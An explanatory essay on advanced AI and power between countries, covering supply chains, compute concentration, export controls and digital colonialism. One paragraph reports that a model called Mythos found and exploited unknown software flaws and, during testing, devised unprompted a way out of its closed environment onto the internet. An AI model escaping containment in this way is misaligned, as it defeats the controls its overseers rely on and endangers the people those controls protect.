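# Advanced AI, power between countries and the risk of digital colonialism

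## What would it mean for AI to concentrate power between countries?

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with the agents and robots that run on them. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Building and running these systems takes refined minerals, electricity, specialised chips, data centres, data and skilled people, and the world relies on a handful of countries and companies for several of these. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2026 report on AI and development, dates American export controls on advanced chips to 2018 and also cites China's controls on rare earths. Some critics describe the position of poorer countries as digital colonialism, by which they mean that foreign control of digital technology lets powerful countries and firms dominate and exploit weaker societies. Judging such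 claims requires knowing how the technology fits together and what power between countries would consist of.

### The supply chain, from mine to chatbot

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which contains that chapter, illustrates the chain with a maize farmer in Brazil who photographs a diseased plant and sends the picture to a chatbot on her phone. The application passes it to a model running on chips in a data centre that may well be in another country, and undersea cables carry the data both ways. Developers in India may have written the application, and an American company may have trained the model. The chips were probably made in a factory in Taiwan using Dutch machines and, earlier in the supply chain, Chinese minerals.

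The AI supply chain starts with minerals. Chipmakers slice wafers from silicon, add traces of elements such as gallium, arsenic and phosphorus to change how the silicon conducts, and wire the transistors together with copper and cobalt. These materials are often easier to find than to refine. Gallium, for example, has no ore of its own. Producers recover it while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, so only a country that already processes bauxite on a large scale can produce much gallium. Chip factories and data centres also need electricity, where the obstacle is mostly delay. The economist Akimitsu (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the whole chain, that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid.

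Chips perform the calculations that AI needs. Making an advanced chip involves several separate industries: design, lithography (printing the circuit pattern with light), fabrication, memory, and the packaging that joins memory and logic into a working unit. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and each machine costs at least $220 million. Chip factories also become more productive as they make more chips, which gives established firms an advantage that money alone can't buy. Many more countries can hope to make older kinds of chip, because the machines for them cost between $5 million and $90 million.

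Data centres house, power, cool and connect the chips. They supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which analysts usually measure in multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip. In June 2025 the world's most expensive AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus in the United States, held more than $7 billion of hardware. Cloud services rent out such capacity, including by the hour, and the few largest providers are called hyperscalers. The World Bank puts the projected 2026 capital spending of five American technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at more than $750 billion, which exceeds Argentina's annual output.

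Data are the text, images, video and records a model learns from. Some are public, some are private, and many are labelled by hand. The model itself is a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. Applications are the products people see, such as chatbots, diagnostic tools and coding assistants. They are built on top of models, and this layer costs the least to enter.

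Most of the other layers have large economies of scale. If a company spends a fixed sum *F* to build something and then *c* to serve each user, its average cost with *n* users is *F*/*n* + *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $1 billion and serving one user costs $5 a year. The average cost in the first year is $1,005 with a million users and $7 with 500 million. A newcomer with few users cannot charge a price near $7 without losing a great deal of money. The gap tends to widen, because more users also bring more data, and engineers and investors gather where the leading firms already are.

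Companies that own several layers of the chain have a further advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) points out that a company with its own cloud and customers can reserve scarce processors for itself, spread its fixed costs over many services, and build its model into software that people already use. A rival with a better application may still have to rent computing capacity from it. Marciniak grants that smaller models, free downloads and rented capacity lower some of these barriers, though they leave the dependence on chips and large data centres in place. These economics apply mainly to generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Not all AI needs the full chain. For example, a model that predicts crop yields from local records can run on a laptop.

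### Training a model and running it

Developers train a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs improve. Training ties up a large cluster of chips, often for months, and the developer pays for it before anyone knows what the model will earn. Running the model, or inference, means passing new inputs through parameters that now stay fixed. Each query costs little, but the total cost grows with use. Akimitsu treats the two stages as one chain of production, in which compute, data and algorithms yield a trained model, and that model plus further compute yields the service people use. A country may therefore have enough compute for one stage but not the other.

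A country depends less on a model's developer if the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its trained parameters. Any country can download such a model and avoid the cost of training one. The developer can't take back a downloaded copy, though it can cut off a customer who reaches a model only through its servers. But the country still needs computing power to run the model. As the World Bank observes in *AI's Political Impact*, running one at scale takes either a domestic data centre full of chips that the major powers control or an account with a commercial cloud provider, often a foreign one.

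How much any of this matters depends on what AI models can do. In 2026 they do both skilled and routine computer work: businesses use them to write, analyse data, translate, deal with customers and develop software. The World Bank reports that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found and exploited previously unknown security flaws in every major web browser its developers tried it on, and in Linux, the software beneath much of modern computing. AI has cut the time for this kind of work from days to as little as a few minutes. During testing, Mythos also devised, unprompted, a way out of its closed environment and onto the internet. Models released since then are more capable.

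AI has changed manual work less than office work, and the size of its economic effect will depend partly on whether it spreads to manual work. Rich countries face more immediate disruption partly because they have many office jobs. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts the share of existing jobs at risk of automation by generative AI at 14.2% in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. These figures don't account for what capable robots could do.

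### Three forms of power

The most familiar form of power is getting others to do what they would not otherwise do. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the extent to which one party can do this to another. He proposed measuring it as the probability that the second party acts under the first party's influence, minus the probability that it would act anyway. In Dahl's example, a student has a 0.01 probability of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 0.99 if his teacher threatens to fail him, so the teacher's power over his reading is 0.98. The same calculation can be applied to governments. If a state would drop a foreign supplier of telecoms equipment with probability 0.2 when left alone, and 0.6 when a larger state threatens its access to AI chips, the larger state's power on that question is 0.4.

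Dahl also distinguished the base of power from its use. The base is all the resources a party could exploit, and it is inert until someone exploits it, usually through a threat or a promise. Chips, data centres and models are part of the base. Counting them is worthwhile, but the count alone doesn't show what other governments do differently because of them.

A second form is setting the rules that others live under. Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, called this structural power in *States and Markets* (1988). Gwynn reprints the central passage in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*. Strange traced this power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Whoever holds it can "decide how things shall be done" without giving orders to anyone in particular. In AI, a country whose companies supply the infrastructure also tends to supply the technical standards,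 terms of service and law that come with it. According to Gwynn, the main criticism of Strange is that she disregarded international agreements and organisations, through which weaker states sometimes get a say in the rules.

Dahl's measure is hard to apply to this sort of power, because there may be no threat to observe. The World Bank's chapter gives a parallel from around 2000, when countries were deciding whether to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. States with closer ties to the European Union were more likely to ratify early, while those closer to the United States were slower or stayed out. The Bank interprets this as dependence influencing countries' decisions without anyone having to say anything. That may be right, but countries with close ties often share tastes and interests too, which could also explain the pattern.

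The third form of concentration is a country no longer needing the others. Most relations between countries rest on some mutual need, and a weaker country's bargaining power often comes only from the harm that a break would do to the stronger one. If a rich country buys data entry and customer service from a poorer one, ending that trade would hurt both. If AI can do the work at home, ending the trade hurts only the seller. The two countries then have a relation of asymmetric dependence, in which one needs the other much more than it is needed. The World Bank lists these tasks as once ideal for sending abroad and now better suited to AI. But no country has reached this kind of independence in making AI itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that American chip designers and cloud companies depend on Asian fabrication, memory and assembly, while the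 Asian factories depend on foreign equipment and materials.

### States, companies and a world of several powers

American companies can lead in AI without America controlling it, and the difference can be measured. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds the squares of each participant's market share on a scale up to 10,000, where 10,000 means a single supplier. American regulators regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. When Akimitsu applied the index to the organisations that produce frontier models, it came to about 490 in 2025. Grouped by country, the same kind of calculation gave 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, though this last figure rests on only 23 models. Many firms compete, but nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

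Whether that amounts to state power depends on how far each government can direct its firms. Governments can refuse export licences, close their markets, change procurement rules or buy a stake. Companies lobby and can threaten to leave, and officials often rely on them to explain the technology those officials are meant to regulate. Governments and companies also have different aims, since a chip company would like to sell to every customer who can pay and its government may want to block some of those sales. Strange saw early that power based on knowledge may lie partly beyond the reach of any state. The distinction between company and state power matters in practice to countries that buy the technology. A country that stores its records with an American cloud provider depends on the company for price and service, and on the United States for the laws that can apply to those records even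 when the server is in the country's own territory.

Power can be concentrated even in a multipolar world, though people often treat the two as opposites. A multipolar world is an international order with several centres of power, none able to dictate to all the rest. The United Nations has 193 members. If three of them each held 32% of the world's AI capacity and the other 190 shared the remaining 4% equally, none of the three could dictate to the other two, so the order would be multipolar. But each of the 190 would have about 0.02%, roughly one fifteen-hundredth of a leading power's share, and the index would be 3,072, far above the regulators' mark.

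How the other 190 countries fare then depends on how the three powers behave. If the powers compete for customers, a small country can use one power's offer to bargain with another and may get good terms. If each power insists that its partners buy everything from it, or if all three impose the same restrictions, the small country loses that choice, even though there are several powers. Middle powers, countries with real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI industry comparable to America's or China's, would fall between the two groups.

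### Four claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about AI and world power often fail to separate four claims. One is that AI capacity is unequal. This is the easiest to establish, because it is a matter of counting who has how many chips, data centres and models.

To show that inequality gives the stronger side leverage, one also needs evidence that the weaker side cannot find a substitute, that it would lose more from a break than the stronger side would, and ideally that it changes its behaviour as a result. A monopoly does not guarantee leverage. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, but nobody expects it to dictate terms to Washington, because it depends on others for much else, including components of those machines.

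The claim that states or companies use their leverage to exploit others requires different evidence. A government might have leverage and not use it, or use it for another purpose, such as keeping weapons from an enemy. Evidence of exploitation has to cover what each side received, what alternatives the weaker side had and who bore the damage. An exchange can be exploitative even if both sides gain. The World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments close the gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. A country could enjoy much of that gain and still have sold its data or labour for less than a fair price. Whether such a bargain should be called "colonialism" is a separate dispute.

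The last claim is that the lead becomes permanent. Because this claim concerns the future, the case for it rests mostly on argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the fact that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once the AI total rivals the human one, growth in the combined effort must speed up enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that a century of technological progress would then happen in less than ten years. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal a ten-year lead at the old rate, and they count extreme, hard-to-reverse concentration of power among the dangers.

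The arithmetic is sound, but a lead grows this way only if the followers don't speed up too. So far capability has spread quickly. By the World Bank's figures, the price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024, and the top place in model rankings has changed hands several times since early 2025. The gap at the frontier could still widen even as older capability gets cheaper. Anyone who claims that a lead will last would have to show what keeps the followers from catching up, such as a shortage of chips that they can't make up for, or a leader whose AI improves itself faster than anyone can copy it.

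## Which countries control what advanced AI is made from?

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes for itself. All other countries together have received less than a fifth. This October 2026 estimate comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's inputs and progress. Epoch AI used customs records to trace chips from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged, to the countries that import them, and then added China's own production.

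The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. China's share is larger, at about 18%, when measured by number of chips instead of computing power. China's shares of chips and computing power together imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference to weaker chip models and export controls.

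### Why the counts differ

Epoch AI has also measured the distribution in other ways, with different results. One dataset lists GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips linked to work as one machine. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes another, which uses company accounts, capital spending and analysts' figures to estimate who owns the chips.

| What Epoch AI measured | Period | United States | China | What the measure misses |
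|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that ended up in each country | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Who owns or uses the chips |
| Performance of GPU clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Clusters that nobody has made public |
| Compute owned by companies | End of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers alone) | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips and rented capacity |

If a company installs chips abroad, as Microsoft might in Ireland, they are Irish by location and American by ownership. The owner doesn't necessarily use the chips, either. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers don't own the hardware on which they train and run their models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Chinese companies also rent capacity outside China, and the ownership count assigns that capacity to the companies that own the chips.

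The cluster list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in early 2025. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese entries as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. This suggests the 15% is too low, yet it is the highest of the three Chinese shares.

The date probably explains part of this. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a steady 2.5-fold rate, the most recent year's sales make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). A share from May 2025 therefore describes a much smaller stock than today's, and the American part has grown faster since. Smuggling accounts for some of the rest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made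 up about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which would lift the Chinese share from about 5% to about 8%.

The unit is also approximate, because Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents using its highest specified speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but a chip's usefulness depends on the task. Still, none of these corrections comes close to reversing the order. The United States leads China by 5 to 1 on the count most favourable to China and by roughly 13 to 1 on the least favourable. The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, and Google alone, with about a quarter of the world's compute, owned nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, are marginal in Epoch AI's list of clusters.

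### Whose land, whose company, whose chips

One project on that list is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and then operate with several American companies. The campus would raise the Emirates' share of the world's compute without making the country independent. In *人工智能计算主权*, a study of "compute sovereignty", Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu assess such cases at three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

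They applied the test to cloud services open to any paying customer. Their census covers nine providers with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. Each provider divides its network into cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres, and tells customers which chips they can rent in each. Anyone can collect this information easily, but as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* warns, it shows only which types of chip are present in a region, not how many.

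ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a census of 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, have AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries have hardware fit for training models, while the other nine can only run them. The United States hosts 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. The census counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, so these figures don't show that China has nearly matched American capacity or that Europe leads both.

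American companies run 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. So American providers must run at least 61 AI regions outside the United States, and Chinese providers at least 17 outside China. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have companies that run these regions. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, an infographic drawn from the Oxford data, lists the United States and China as the only countries with AI chips from domestic suppliers, and gives American chipmakers more than 95% of the total.

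The census leaves out smaller local providers, so a country that fails the second level may still have some domestically owned capacity. Attracting foreign data centres makes a country's supply of compute more secure, but it uses local land, water and power.

### Brazil as an example

Brazil, where the farmer in the World Bank's example lives, passes the first level. It is the only country in South America that hosts AI hardware from the nine providers, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. The Brazilian state can therefore inspect and tax the building that houses the hardware, and set rules for the models that run there.

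Brazil fails at the second level because none of the nine providers is Brazilian. Brazil has its own data centre companies, such as Scala, but the census does not cover them. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American investigators obtain a warrant for data that an American provider holds anywhere in the world. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach abroad.

Brazil also fails the third level. When the chips wear out or become outdated, their replacements will almost certainly be designed in the US, and the US government can refuse to license their export. Brazil therefore has the authority to shut down an AI region by itself, but it could not keep one running if both the provider and the chip supplier withdrew.

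### Compute North, South and Desert

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, reports an earlier census, from October 2023, near the start of the boom. It recorded which Nvidia chips the six American and Chinese providers offered in each of 187 regions. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries and territories hosted chips suited to training, either the A100 of 2020 or the H100 of 2023. The paper calls this group the Compute North, and all its members except India were in what it calls the Global North. Another 13, the Compute South, had only the V100 of 2017, which was still adequate for running models. Every other country was in the Compute Desert, with no AI chips in any of the six providers' regions.

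Export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why most other countries had old chips too. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that distance matters less for training a model than for running one. A developer can send a training job to a distant American data centre, so providers concentrated their best chips where the first large customers were. A voice assistant, by contrast, responds too slowly if the server is far away, so providers spread the chips for running models more evenly. If newer chips just take time to reach distant markets, the gap should narrow on its own. But it could last if early customers and economies of scale keep attracting new investment to the same places.

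The label "Desert" is misleading for some of these countries. Finland was classed as a Desert because the six providers offered no Nvidia AI chips there, but it hosted LUMI, a European supercomputer with nearly 12,000 GPUs. Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates were also classed as Deserts, although they have money and diplomatic connections that poor countries lack.

Progress between the two censuses is also hard to measure. The number of countries able to train models rose from 17 to 24, but the second census added three providers and may have counted more kinds of chip. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100 chips in 2023, but Brazil is the only South American country still in the newer count. Presumably the providers no longer offer chips that old, or the researchers no longer count them.

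### Who runs the data centres outside America?

The value of data centre projects gives a rough idea of their size, which a count of regions cannot. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. The researchers searched country by country until the autumn of 2024, first with an AI search tool, and checked every entry by hand. For each project, they recorded the nationality of the operator, the company that runs the facility or provides its cloud service.

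American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total value because they are larger. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the value is 56%. Chinese operators account for 5% of the total value and almost none of the value of projects with a reported AI use, though poor disclosure in China probably makes both figures too low. Companies from the host country account for 11% of the value. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the chips used American designs.

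The largest uncertainty is that 36% of the value has no identifiable operator. The American share would stay at 48% if none of those projects had an American operator, and rise to 84% if all of them did. Some of the projects may never open, as 12% had already been delayed, cancelled or otherwise seriously set back. The search could also have skewed the sample, because the standard question was about "sovereign" computing projects and partnerships with large companies.

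Operators matter because a government can claim legal authority over its own companies wherever they work. Richardson and colleagues estimate how far American authority might extend. They take 54% as the share of the world's computing capacity that stands in the United States and add the American-run 48% of the rest, which gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76%. The 54% describes computing in general, and AI is more concentrated than that. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites a count by the insurer Allianz Trade, in which the United States has 45% of the world's operational data centres but has received 72% of the AI compute. If we start from that 72%, leave out China's 10% and count 56% of the remaining 18% as American-run, American legal claims would cover about 82% of the world's AI compute.

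A legal claim is weaker than control, because the host country has a claim of its own, the company may resist, and the two governments may have to negotiate. But few host countries can play American and Chinese operators off against each other. The data link investment to American but not Chinese operators in 26 countries, to Chinese but not American operators in eight, and to both only in Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

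### The other layers

Chip design and manufacture are even more concentrated than data centres, but different countries lead in each. Nvidia, an American company, leads in design, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates fabrication, using ASML's lithography machines. American efforts to bring production home have only partly changed this. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* reported in October 2026 that TSMC was expanding its commitments in Arizona, but the new factories still rely on suppliers around the world, and ASML was forecasting limits on its own supply.

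China's strength lies earlier in the supply chain. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China accounts for about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and a little over 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers. Even that small share can matter, because a factory can stop if it lacks an input that makes up a tiny part of its costs.

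The United States leads everyone else in investment by a wide margin. The World Bank's projection for capital spending by five American companies in 2026 alone is over twice the value of all 775 projects in Richardson and colleagues' list. The comparison is loose because some of that spending goes abroad or has nothing to do with AI, and many of the listed projects have no published value.

The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models in data to August 2026, according to Poleg in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. But China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

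A country that leads in one layer of AI, such as chips, won't necessarily win customers in the next, such as models. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) describes how the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A cloud company that has bought Nvidia chips can use them to offer customers a Chinese model. The United States then has influence over the data centre's supply of hardware, while a Chinese developer has shaped what the model will and won't output.

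Gaps between countries in AI use are harder to measure than gaps in chip ownership, but internet servers give an indirect indication. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, the United States hosted half of the world's secure internet servers in 2024 and other high-income countries hosted 41%, leaving 9% for everyone else. Per person, the United States had 200 times as many servers as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. The gap in AI use must be far smaller, since a student in Nairobi can use an American chatbot even though Kenya has none of the 132 AI regions. The server figures are a better guide to which countries could host such services themselves.

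### Positions that governments overlook

A detailed breakdown of the AI supply chain shows more roles for middle powers, most of which look almost irrelevant when only chips and data centres are counted. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a Cambridge study of 47 countries and territories, divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity. A country has a position in an element if a company headquartered there supplies it, or if the work takes place on the country's territory. The United States and China hold positions in most or all of the layers. Japan has positions in many layers but in few elements of each, while most European countries have several positions in fewer layers. Many countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have only a few positions, often in one or two layers.

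Switzerland and Vietnam show why the positions a country's companies hold need to be counted separately from those on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of the activities that Liu and Turobov recorded takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips for other firms. The Swiss government can regulate and tax the head offices where companies decide what to make and whom to supply, but most of the physical work happens under other governments. Vietnam's government can license the factories, supply them with power or close them, but the foreign owners decide whether to expand or move elsewhere. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of position amounts to government control by itself.

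The positions countries hold in the AI supply chain don't always match what their governments write about AI. Across 117 policy documents, about a third of all references to the supply chain concern four elements: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules on where data is stored, and national datasets. A third of the 137 elements are never mentioned. The documents tend to name finished products such as language models and omit the materials, design work, packaging and networking equipment behind them. Some countries therefore hold positions that their strategies leave out. Policies can also name elements where a country holds no position. India's policies, for example, name eight elements in the talent layer, but that doesn't mean India holds eight positions there.

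A government may leave an industry out of its AI strategy but still support it. For example, a ministry may have supported a chemicals manufacturer for decades without thinking of it as part of AI. But officials who don't know that the AI industry relies on that manufacturer are unlikely to bring it up when they negotiate for chips. The method also gives every element equal weight, so the number of positions is a poor guide to their importance. The Dutch monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines counts as one position, and so does a share in a market where twenty other countries sell the same thing.

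## How does control of AI become leverage over other countries?

When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies, even those with no presence in America. It could do this largely because much of the world's money passes through banks and payment systems that American law can reach. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of power weaponised interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

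### Hubs and the governments that can reach them

In the theory, a network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because they can reach more users that way. If a payment service's chance of gaining the next bank is proportional to the number of banks it already has, a service with 1,000 banks is ten times as likely to gain the next bank as a service with 100. Eventually most of the traffic runs through a few hubs, and a member who dislikes a hub gains little by leaving on its own. Companies build these networks to save money, without considering foreign policy. But every hub is under some government's authority, usually that of the United States or another rich country.

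A government can collect the information that passes through a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. It can also limit others' use of the hub or punish them for using it, which is the chokepoint effect. In AI, a chokepoint is a layer of the supply chain held by so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can deny it to others.

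A government needs more than a hub on its territory to gather information through it or shut other countries out. It needs legal authority over the firm that runs the hub, and domestic laws and agencies through which to give that firm orders. Other countries must also find the hub very hard to avoid. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers, with the internet. Through SWIFT, the United States and its allies could do both, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over data without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut another country off.

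Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who founded the study of interdependence, expected such imbalances to shrink as rival hubs appeared, and stressed that dependence usually runs both ways. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs are self-reinforcing in the short to medium term, though they accept that networks may change over a longer period. They also exclude commodities with many sellers from their theory. The theory fits AI chips well, since they have one dominant designer and one dominant manufacturer, but it fits AI applications badly because customers can usually find another supplier.

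Even a perfect choke point gives a supplier leverage only if the target country would rather comply than go without. Suppose a cut-off would cost the country *L* a year, the country could replace a share *s* of what it lost, and it puts the probability that the supplier will carry out the threat at *p*. Its expected loss from refusing is *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. If *L* is $10 billion, *s* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.5, that loss is $3 billion a year, so the country should refuse any demand that would cost it more. This calculation leaves out pride, precedent and voters, which governments also care about. But it explains why a supplier with a near-monopoly can still fail to get its way if the buyer doubts that it will give up the sales.

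### Chips, from outright bans to rented computing power

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which countries may buy them. Its authority rests on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The United States therefore meets the legal condition in Farrell and Newman's theory even when the factory is foreign.

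*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces the effort to limit Chinese companies' computing power to October 2022. The first controls limited the performance of chips that companies could sell to China without a licence. Nvidia designed versions of its chips that fell just inside the limits, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limits a year later.

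In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could have bought chips with few restrictions, while most other countries would have faced limits on quantity. The rule would also have controlled the export of some models' trained parameters. Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not fully set one out, leaving companies unsure which parts of the old guidance still applied.

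The Bureau next loosened the controls in January 2026, when it began to consider sales to China of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of refusing nearly all of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licensing records that a committee of Congress later released. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau approved about a quarter of them between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. The records mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has said that it stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences.

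Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, as long as the chips were in another country. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this practice.

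The new rule still controls chips and doesn't define remote access to them as an export, though news reports often describe it as a control on remote access. A company needs a licence to ship the chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries of such companies count too. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers only after the chips arrive, it needs a licence at that point. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

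"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked to work as one, so operators can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites.

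Published accounts give different dates for the rule. The Bureau's press release is dated 15 November 2026, and the Bureau filed the text for public inspection on 16 November. Under the official text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold on that date have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January.

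A second part of the rule matters more to countries that have no dispute with the United States. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its ultimate parent company is American. A Brazilian company that wants its own AI data centre must now wait for American permission, while an American competitor in the same city only has to make sure that the exporter reports the shipment. The stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted to China, but the exemption also favours American ownership of computing power in other countries.

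The effects began before most of the deadlines. Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Dell and Supermicro told buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The Financial Times, which broke the story on 26 November, could not establish whether the halt was temporary. It also reported that banks withheld about $500 million in credit from a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to seldon.report's summary, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

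The rule also helps Washington watch who uses American chips, because data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must now investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The panopticon and chokepoint effects depend on each other here, since nobody can enforce a limit on remote users without knowing who they are.

It is less clear how much of this is leverage. The controls on China are mainly meant to deny access. The Bureau wants to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models that could support military and intelligence work, and isn't offering chips in exchange for a change of policy. The pressure on third countries is closer to leverage. The Bureau warns that it will look for governments that "tolerate evasion", and lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. So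 far, only companies and banks are reported to have changed their behaviour. The warning would count as power over a country in Dahl's sense only if it changed what a government does, for example by getting it to police its data centres on Washington's behalf.

### Switching off services and models

A provider can cut off a cloud service or a hosted model immediately, while chips that a buyer already has keep working for years after a ban. Two disputes in 2025, both involving Microsoft, made the risk of being cut off familiar to governments outside the United States.

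In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft responded that it had never stopped providing services to the court. Both statements can be true, since the first is about Khan and the second is about the court. How far Microsoft was responsible for disconnecting him is still disputed.

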